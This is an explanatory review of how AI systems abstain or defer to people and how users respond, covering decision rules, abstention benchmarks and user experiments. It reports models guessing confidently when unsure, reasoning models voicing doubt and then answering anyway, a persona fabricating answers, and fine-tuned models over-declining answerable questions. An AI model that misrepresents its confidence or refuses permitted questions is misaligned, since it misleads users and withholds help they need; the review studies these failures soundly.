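# How people respond when an AI system abstains or defers: what is known and what studies are needed

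## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain or defer?

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer on a case or question. It defers when it abstains and passes the case to a particular person, who must then decide. Designers build both into systems whose mistakes can have serious consequences. Software that reads medical images can leave the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a chatbot can reply that it does not know. The idea is nearly as old as machine recognition. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read printed characters, treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the issue urgent again because they reply fluently to almost any question, whether or not the reply is true.

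When an AI system abstains from judging whether a scan shows a tumour, it avoids a possible error, but someone still has to make the judgement. The value of the abstention depends on how well that person does.

### Five replies to one medical question

Suppose a patient uploads a photo of a mole to her clinic's app, which estimates whether moles are melanomas. The app can return a diagnosis, or it can respond in several other ways that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech.

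If the app displays "no result for this image" and stops, it has abstained, and nobody is handling the case unless the patient takes it elsewhere. If it adds the photograph to the queue of the clinic's dermatologist, it has deferred. The message the dermatologist then sees is the deferral notice. The designer chooses its wording, including whether to tell the dermatologist that the system left the case undecided and whether to include the model's best guess.

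Refusal is specific to chatbots. A chatbot may reply "I can't help with that" because the patient's photograph of her mole is too blurred for the model to judge, or because the developer has a rule against giving diagnoses. Under such a rule, the chatbot declines questions it would have answered correctly. The patient often cannot tell which reason applies, though only a refusal for lack of knowledge gives her some evidence that her case is hard.

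If an app tells a patient that a mole is "probably harmless, about 80% sure," it is hedging. A hedge contains an answer, and the patient can act on it. The app might instead ask whether the mole has changed shape in recent months, which postpones the choice between answering and abstaining until the patient replies.

Researchers define abstention in different ways. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals on grounds of harm. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no answer or lacks necessary detail, the model's confidence in its reply is too low, or the question or reply conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. It counts a reply that disclaims an answer and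 then offers one as partial abstention. This broad definition suits a survey of engineering methods better than a study of how people respond, because a hedged reply still gives the reader an answer to rely on and a full abstention does not.

### When a system should answer

The standard rule for abstaining comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of *c*, for instance because the patient has to wait. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for answering and *c* for abstaining. The system should therefore answer when *p* is at least 1 − *c*, and abstain otherwise.

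With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the system answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability to follow this rule, because the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. When there are only two possible answers and the penalty is above 0.5, the system never abstains, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

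The rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing them exactly is impossible in practice. A model that reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right 70% of the time will answer many cases on which it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the mole example, "melanoma" and "harmless" would each have their own threshold.

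In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Engineers judge such a model by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. If the model is right more often when its confidence is higher, raising the threshold lowers both. Neither number means much alone, because a model can avoid all errors by answering nothing.

### Passing the case to a person

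Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty, *c*, for abstaining. When a person takes over, the penalty depends on how likely that person is to get the case wrong. If we replace *c* with the person's probability of error, the model answers when it is at least as likely to be right as the person and defers otherwise. A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore keep a case if the dermatologist has a 55% chance of getting it right, but a model that is 90% likely to be right should defer if her chance is 97%. Learning to defer means training a model to make this comparison. A designer can also add the cost of the person's time to the penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to defer so as to improve both accuracy and fairness, and Mozannar and Sontag devised a way to train one model that both predicts and defers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) trace the development from Chow's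 rule to this work in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*.

Designers cannot observe how likely a person is to be right on a new case, so the comparison relies on records of past human decisions. Bondi and colleagues built a simple version for wildlife photographs, many of them empty because wind or heat had triggered the camera. Their model gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. They then looked for the range of middle scores where deferring to a person would raise overall accuracy most, while capping the deferral rate (the share of cases passed to people). On the historical records, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between the two on every photograph would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. They chose to defer 1% of the photographs, which still gave an expected gain in accuracy over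 either alone.

### What the arrangement gets right as a whole

The accuracy of model and person together is a weighted average:

joint accuracy = (coverage × model's accuracy on answered cases) + (deferral rate × person's accuracy on deferred cases)

The deferral rate equals one minus coverage. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the model answers 800 and is right on 95% of them. It defers the other 200, on which it would have been right 60% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time.

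| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Correct among the 800 | Correct among the 200 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which always answers | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| A person, at 70% | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| A person told of the deferral, at 58% | 760 | 116 | 876 |

Deferral adds 20 correct decisions if people remain 70% accurate on the deferred cases. If learning that the system has deferred lowers their accuracy to 58%, the clinic would get more correct decisions by letting the model answer every case. The break-even point is 60%, the model's own accuracy on the cases it defers. A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases. A dermatologist who is right on 90% of all moles may well be right on only 70% of the ones the model defers, since blurred or unusual images are hard for people too.

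The total of 900 depends on the independence assumption that people decide deferred cases as they would with no AI involved. The 70% in the second row came from people working alone, and the calculation applies it unchanged to people who know a machine has passed them the case. Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier work either made this assumption or assumed that people maximise utility. They also observe that researchers had evaluated deferral systems on labels from people who did not know they were part of any such system. People can do better or worse on deferred cases than the assumption predicts. If a deferral notice made them more careful and raised their accuracy to 75%, the total would be 910. Experiments, beginning with Bondi and colleagues' own, have often contradicted the independence assumption, and some researchers now design deferral rules that model human behaviour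 directly.

### Why language models tend to guess

Language models often answer when they should abstain under Chow's rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

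The second stage should correct this, but developers tune their models to do well on tests, and the tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, this penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at best. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

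They propose printing a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a target of 0.9, each error loses nine points, so the average score for a guess with probability *p* of being correct is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.9. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − *t* for abstaining.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain when it is unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, then gave them questions from school arithmetic, medical exams and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got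 more than 10% wrong.

Building the penalty into training did change behaviour. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model this way on competition mathematics, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total, and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. But correct answers also fell, from about 89% to about 63%, so the model lost some 26 correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding about 9 wrong ones. Wen and colleagues report a similar problem with other training methods, where models fine-tuned on examples of abstention declined questions they should have answered.

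### How well current models abstain

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It includes questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises, lack necessary details, concern matters of opinion or have answers that have gone out of date. One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram that omits the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

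Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare with versions that lacked it. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where this training raises accuracy. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave final answers that didn't reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on them. Kirichenko and colleagues counted hedges and clarifying questions as abstentions, so a stricter definition would have produced lower abstention rates.

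Some of this holds for later models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that process images and text on more than 6,000 pictures paired with instructions for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object named in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% where the instruction could have meant more than one object. Models in the GPT-5.4 family again abstained less with more reasoning effort.

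Models' handling of plain factual questions has changed faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs an index that adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero when the index launched in November 2025. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, when it could have abstained. A recent leaderboard from Artificial Analysis has Gemini 4 Carbon first at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 48. Part of that gain comes from greater knowledge, since the best accuracy also rose, from 39% to 68%. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. In an early September 2026 edition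 from Artificial Analysis, a very small model had the lowest rate, 1%.

Leading models now differ widely, according to the newest comparison. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a false answer. The table shows results for three of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

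| Model | Right answer listed: correct | Right answer listed: wrong | Right answer listed: abstained | Right answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | under 1% | 2% |

Astra answered just over a third of the questions in the first version and got about nine in ten of those right. Sol gave more correct answers but also far more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, Astra scores higher when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.6 points. In medicine, the penalty would nearly always be larger than that.

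Removing the right answer from the list should have led every model to abstain, but it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Astra still picked a wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the list had no right one. Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as a mistake when the right answer is available. This is harsher than Chow's rule, under which a model with little idea of the answer should abstain whether or not the answer is on the list. Language models also wrote the questions, and no expert in the field checked them, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable responses to faulty questions.

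## How do people understand and judge an AI that gives no answer?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two of her medicines together, and it replies, "I'm unable to answer that question." She can read this reply in at least five ways. The system may be incapable of answering such questions, in which case she should doubt whatever else it has told her about medicines. It may answer only when it is likely to be right, in which case she should trust its other answers more. It may have searched and found nothing, which would suggest that few people have studied the combination. Its developer may have a rule against medical advice, in which case she learns nothing from the reply about how hard her question is. Or she may have worded the question badly and should try again.

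Designers generally hope users will see abstention as a sign of care. Experiments have found little evidence that people see it that way on their own, although some professionals who used an abstaining system in their work did.

### Satisfaction with true answers, false answers and refusals

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 599 adults in the United States. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each participant 18 questions, each with one reply that appeared to come from a live AI system. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and included whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow gum. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare two-sentence answers to each question, one true and one false.

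Each group saw 18 replies. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and another two saw four. The remaining replies were half true answers and half false ones. In each pair of groups with the same number of refusals, one group's refusals said only "I'm unable to answer that question". The other group's also gave a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of every answer on a similar scale.

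| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Perceived accuracy: true answers | Perceived accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2 refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
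| 4 refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers. Their satisfaction was 0.7 to 0.8 points lower with false answers, and a further 1.1 to 1.8 points lower with refusals.

This result doesn't show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to no answer. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but still just above the middle of the scale. They learned only at the end that some answers were deliberately false, and they never learned which ones. When a participant gave a false answer 3 for satisfaction, it might well have been right as far as she knew. The wording of the satisfaction question also put refusals at a disadvantage, because participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and a refusal doesn't contain one. When Nahar and colleagues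 asked at the end whether people would rather get some answer from an AI system than none, the average response was 3.03, close to neutral.

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. When 2 of 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals by 0.68 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). With 4 refusals, the gain was only 0.18 points, and the interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.39, so there may have been no gain. Even a rare refusal with a reason scored more than a point below a false answer. It is not clear why the benefit shrank. People who saw four explained refusals read each of the two reasons twice in nearly the same words, and may have come to see them as stock excuses. The experiment compared only two frequencies, 11% and 22%, so it cannot show at what frequency reasons stop helping.

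Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.049). The difference came almost entirely from the low scores for the two refusals, because people rated the true and false answers much the same in both groups.

### Careful or incapable?

Nahar and colleagues did not find that refusals made people think better of the answers the system did give, as they should have if people took refusals as a sign of care. Perceived accuracy hardly differed among the five groups, either for true answers or for false ones. Participants also estimated the AI's confidence in each reply on a scale from 0 to 100. Their estimates were about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers, so they understood that a refusal signalled doubt about that question. But they did not think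 the AI was more confident in its answers if it sometimes refused.

Participants in this experiment were right not to take refusals as a sign that the remaining answers were more reliable. The researchers had rotated the refusals among the questions, so the system was no more likely to refuse a hard question than an easy one. Half of the remaining answers were false, however often the system refused. A real system that abstains when its confidence is low should usually make fewer errors on the questions it does answer. The experiment shows that people don't assume a system is selective after seeing a few refusals. They might still learn that a system is selective if it really is and they can check its answers.

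Participants did not conclude that the system was incapable either. They rated it on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. On a five-point scale, the system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the systems that did refuse (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). On average, participants were close to neutral about whether a refusal is a sign of failure (2.99). They were slightly more inclined to agree that refusals are frustrating (3.35), so people can evidently dislike a refusal without thinking much worse of the system.

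An earlier experiment with a different kind of system had a similar result. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, gave 108 adults in the United Kingdom phrases from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Participants decided which product each phrase described, with help from software that suggested answers. Its suggestions were always right on the 20 clear phrases. The other 10 were ambiguous, such as a phrase about quality mattering most, whatever the brand. On these, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none. The researchers had told the third group that the software could not reach a decision on some phrases. Afterwards, participants rated the software from 1 to 7.

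| Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | Perceived performance | Perceived competence | Perceived trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None (the software abstained) | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that abstaining does not damage a system's credibility. However, abstaining could still have lowered perceived competence by as much as 0.7 points, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, with about 36 people in each group. The ratings also didn't fall significantly when the software was wrong on every ambiguous phrase, a third of the total, even though its suggestions led people to make errors. If people failed to notice so many errors, their ratings are a poor measure of how they judge abstention. Nahar and colleagues'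 larger sample is better evidence that a few refusals have little effect on a system's reputation.

### People who want a definite answer

Psychologists use the term *need for cognitive closure* for the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Someone with a strong need for closure tends to settle on an answer quickly and stick to it. Nahar and colleagues measured this need by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

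People's overall judgement of the system depended on this need. Among people whose need was one standard deviation above average, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Among people one standard deviation below average, it scored 0.24 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. These opposite tendencies help explain why the groups' average ratings were so similar.

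People with a stronger need for closure were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a weaker need. A developer who made a chatbot answer more often to please users who dislike refusals would therefore expose those users to errors they are less likely to notice.

Contrary to what Nahar and colleagues expected, people with a stronger need for closure didn't react more strongly to individual refusals. The gap in satisfaction between an answer and a refusal was 1.9 to 2 points at every level of need. The researchers also measured this trait rather than varying it, so differences between people with a stronger and weaker need for closure may be due to something else associated with the trait.

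### Refusals under content rules

A chatbot may also refuse because its developer forbids the answer. Nahar and colleagues used a bare refusal, one that gave no reason, so their participants could have suspected such a rule. Commercial chatbots have often left users with the same doubt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their wording, examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models also relied on similar stock sentences. Newer models vary their wording more and give a reason more often.

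The reason an AI gives no answer matters because a refusal under a content rule implies a judgement about the request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) restricts the word "refusal" to replies that decline a request to maintain safety and ethical standards, and describes these replies as embedding moral judgements. Some even criticise the user for asking. A person with an innocent question may feel accused by such a reply, but is unlikely to feel accused by one that says the system could not find enough information.

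Much of the research on how people react to refusals looks at refusals based on content rules. Pasch (2026), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. According to Nahar and colleagues, he found that refusals on ethical grounds did substantially worse than ordinary replies. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied users' views of the safeguards that make chatbots decline requests. Participants preferred a refusal with an explanation to one without, but preferred full compliance to either.

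These findings do not show how people would react to a chatbot that refuses because it doesn't know the answer. When a rule stops a chatbot from answering, the user loses an answer that the chatbot could have given, so it is natural to prefer compliance. A chatbot that doesn't know can only offer a guess instead of refusing, so the preference for compliance over refusal in Zheng and colleagues' study is no evidence that people want chatbots to guess.

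The benefit of giving reasons seems to hold more widely. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, compared several ways of declining a request. People found brief denials with no justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* likewise reports that users generally prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest a limit, since reasons helped little when refusals were frequent.

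Giving a reason may make a refusal more acceptable because it tells people that a content rule didn't cause the refusal, or simply because it shows that the system tried to find an answer. Both reasons in the experiment did both, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### What professionals made of "I don't know"

Ratings measure how much people like a refusal but not what they take it to mean. The best source on that is a set of interviews about AVA, a chatbot that answers questions on economic development and public policy from a library of World Bank reports. Before AVA answers, a second model checks how many of the draft's claims the reports support and whether the sources agree. If the evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA replies that it does not know, briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a trial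 in 2025. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, interviewed 20 of them, including university lecturers, charity staff and start-up founders.

Some interviewees thought AVA abstained because there was nothing to find, and took this as a sign of a gap in the research. One researcher said "I don't know" was "half of the answer" to what he was looking for. Others blamed their own wording. One systematically rephrased his questions until he got a result, and another used abstentions as a prompt for brainstorming.

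Several interviewees took abstention as a sign that AVA was careful. One said that AVA "does not fabricate", and another contrasted it with general chatbots that answer even when they are unsure. Another compared AVA, when it abstains, to a reserved colleague who wants you to think for yourself.

Two interviewees thought abstention showed the system's limitations. One of them said that if AVA kept replying "I don't know", he would use Google. Another interviewee found the phrase "rude" and wanted AVA to respond with a suggestion, like a search engine's "did you mean" prompt. Even people who valued AVA's honesty pointed out that they still had no answer. One proposed that AVA ask for missing details, such as a year or a particular mineral, and help the user refine the question.

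A user who takes an abstention as a sign of a research gap may be wrong. AVA at first had a library of only about 50 reports and abstained on 40% to 70% of questions. After the World Bank team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports on 9 July 2025, the rate fell below 10%. Many of the early abstentions evidently happened because the library was small, not because research was lacking. Even the larger library contains only World Bank reports, so AVA may find nothing on a subject that others have studied thoroughly. Users need to know which sources the system searched to interpret an abstention correctly.

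Karnatak and colleagues argue that the larger library also changed how users saw abstention, which they came to see as caution once it was rare. This is plausible and fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that reasons help more when refusals are rare. But it rests on an interpretation of interviews rather than a comparison of users' views before and after the change. The interviewees were volunteers, so they were probably keener on AVA than most users, 73% of whom used it in only one session. Most of the researchers worked for the World Bank, which supplied the reports.

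The interviewees seem to have accepted abstention more readily than the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. A false figure in a policy paper could have damaged the interviewees' professional reputations. AVA also gave reasons for abstaining and suggested what to try next, and many of the interviewees already trusted World Bank reports. No study has varied these conditions separately, so it is hard to say which matters most.

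### Hedged answers

A system that is unsure can hedge instead of abstaining. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied first-person hedges like the one in their title. According to Nahar and colleagues, these hedges lowered people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Karnatak and colleagues add that hedging could reduce excessive reliance and improve people's accuracy.

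Exact wording makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it followed different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
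| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases could easily be chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. When a reply began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", almost nobody relied on the answer that followed. A hedge this strong comes close to an abstention because the reader sets the answer aside and has to look elsewhere, though they have still seen the answer and may remember it.

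A hedge also shows people how doubtful a particular answer is. Refusals did not change how people judged the system's other answers in an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, so a designer who wants users to know which answers are reliable may do better to attach a confidence level to each answer than to expect users to infer reliability from refusals. This could make the system less popular, because people in the experiment tended to be more satisfied with replies in which they thought the AI was confident, including false ones. For false answers, the average correlation between perceived confidence and satisfaction was 0.51, though this does not show that perceived confidence caused the satisfaction.

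### Would training on user ratings penalise abstention?

Developers use people's opinions to train chatbots as well as to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they favour. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. In their example, a user asks what the capital of Pennsylvania was in 1850 and sees two replies, one naming the wrong town and the other explaining that the model is not confident enough to answer. The user may suspect that the first is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. If enough raters do the same, training will reward guessing more than admitting doubt.

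Their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a developer used the average satisfaction ratings directly as the model's score, and take the case most favourable to abstention, in which refusals are rare and come with a reason. A true answer then scores 3.77, a false answer 2.99 and a refusal 1.91. If a guess has probability *p* of being true, its average score is:

3.77*p* + 2.99(1 − *p*) = 2.99 + 0.78*p*

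This is higher than 1.91 even when *p* is zero, so the model should guess however little it knows. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score both errors and abstentions as zero. These ratings are worse because they put an abstention below an error. To make the model abstain whenever it was less than 90% confident, the developer would have to score each false answer at about −15, even though the lowest rating on the scale is 1.

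The calculation shows the direction of the incentive, but not what happens in real training. Nahar and colleagues did not train a model. Their participants rated one reply at a time and could not tell which answers were false, whereas a developer can have raters check the facts or can penalise errors separately. Mohamadi and colleagues penalised errors separately when they trained a small model, and it abstained far more often as a result. Some recent commercial models also abstain often. GPT-6 Astra, for example, declined most of the Arctic research questions that Wilcox and colleagues set, even when the right answer was among the options. User ratings may push models towards guessing, but developers can evidently counteract this.

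A more basic objection is that satisfaction in an experiment without stakes does not measure benefit. Nahar and colleagues paid participants $2.94 regardless of how well they judged the answers. Participants did not have to act on the answers, and believing a false one did them no harm. In that setting, a false answer may be more interesting than a refusal. A patient who acts on a false answer about her medicines could end up in hospital, and she might then wish the chatbot had refused. Nahar and colleagues accept much of this. They say that dissatisfaction alone does not justify making a system refuse less, and that systems for medicine or law may need to prioritize refusals when evidence is limited.

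False answers can also do harm that satisfaction ratings miss, because a user who believes a made-up answer has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. In a 2025 experiment by Kaate and colleagues, people asked an AI-generated persona questions, including some that it had no information to answer. According to Nahar and colleagues, the persona made up an answer to those questions 52% of the time, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of these cases.

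Satisfaction still matters, because dissatisfied users can leave. Karnatak and colleagues report that repeated abstentions led some people to switch from AVA to other tools. If those tools answer everything, AVA's abstentions no longer protect them. Karnatak and colleagues propose that a system that abstains should explain why, suggest what kind of tool might help and write a better question for the user to ask it. They also advise developers to track how often people reword a question, give up or come back after an abstention, because the abstention rate alone doesn't show whether users got what they needed.

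## Do people decide as well after a deferral as they would alone?

People sometimes decide better after a deferral and sometimes worse. A deferral notice made people more accurate in an experiment with wildlife photographs, but in an experiment with hospital clinicians, a similar notice seems to have led them to miss treatments that patients needed. In a third experiment, people did equally well whether or not they knew that an AI system had chosen their cases.

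### Why a system might hide its prediction

The main reason to hide the model's best guess from the person who takes over a case is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of this tendency with 19,774 participants in total. They distinguish errors of commission, such as a doctor prescribing antibiotics because software wrongly reports pneumonia, from errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking pneumonia because the software did not flag it.

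According to Romeo and Conti, people rely too much on an AI system when they are overloaded and when its output is hard to check. A more accurate system can make this worse, because people who trust it check its output less. Experience and confidence in one's own judgement reduce this over-reliance, but experienced professionals still show it. Explanations of the system's reasoning often make people more willing to accept it without making their decisions more accurate.

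Hiding a doubtful prediction prevents errors of commission, since the person has no recommendation to follow, but it does not prevent errors of omission. It could even cause more of them when someone expects a warning and sees nothing.

### An experiment with deferred wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues tested the effects of both the deferral notice and the model's prediction. They recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and taught them to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They told participants that an AI model would help and sometimes defer. Participants then practised with the model on ten photographs, nine of which it had classified correctly.

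In the main task, each participant judged 80 photographs on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The model had deferred on all 80, but participants did not know this. The researchers chose the photographs so that half contained an animal and the model's predictions were correct for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The researchers varied which photographs went with which message, so differences in difficulty between photographs cannot explain the results.

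| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral notice shown | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Deferral notice hidden | 58.4% | about 56.5% |

The two approximate figures were calculated from the published averages. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, so the task was hard under every condition. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message (p < 0.001). Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average.

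The 58.4% is not quite the accuracy of people working alone, because participants knew about the AI, had practised with it, and saw the photographs without a message mixed in with the others. Someone who had just read that the model had deferred on one photograph might have assumed that an unmarked photograph was easier and looked at it less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point difference could come from less care on unmarked photographs rather than more care on marked ones. The experiment cannot separate these two effects because it had no group that had never heard of the AI.

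Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs also took the survey. The notice improved accuracy for both, although their results otherwise differed somewhat from the other participants' results. Two people are too few to show how experts in general would respond.

### Why the model's predictions did harm

When the model had got a photograph wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, compared with 50.6% when they saw no message. When the model had got a photograph right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, so the predictions did more harm than good.

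Bondi and colleagues attribute this imbalance to people and the model finding the same photographs difficult. Participants who had not seen the prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions could therefore fix only the roughly one-third of judgements that were wrong, while wrong predictions could spoil the half that were right. Judging by the net changes, about one in six of the judgements that could change did so in either case, so people weren't much more receptive to wrong predictions than to right ones.

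These figures give a rough rule for when to show a prediction. If the model is right on a share *p* of the deferred cases, showing its prediction without a notice changes people's accuracy by:

5.1*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is positive only when *p* is above about 63%. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs, so showing its predictions would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. The loss in the experiment was larger, 1.8 points, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right only half the time.

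The 63% figure applies to one task and may be too high even for that task. The model had been right on nine of the ten practice photographs, so participants had reason to trust it too much on the deferred ones. People might use the model's predictions better if designers told them how often it is right on deferred cases.

People also followed the model more when they were unsure. Seeing its prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high. Showing the model's guess on deferred cases is therefore a bad idea. These cases tend to be hard for people too, so the guess has the most influence where the model is least reliable.

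The deferral notice seems to have given participants some protection against wrong predictions. When they saw a wrong prediction together with the notice, their accuracy stayed near 50% instead of falling to 41.9%. A designer who has to show the prediction should therefore at least say that the system would have deferred.

### What the notice added to the whole system

Bondi and colleagues' system deferred only 1% of photographs, so a gain of 3.5 points on those adds 0.035 points to the combined accuracy of model and person. Out of 5,000 photographs, about 50 would go to a person, and the notice would lead to fewer than two more correct answers. If the system deferred 20% of its cases, the same effect would add 0.7 points.

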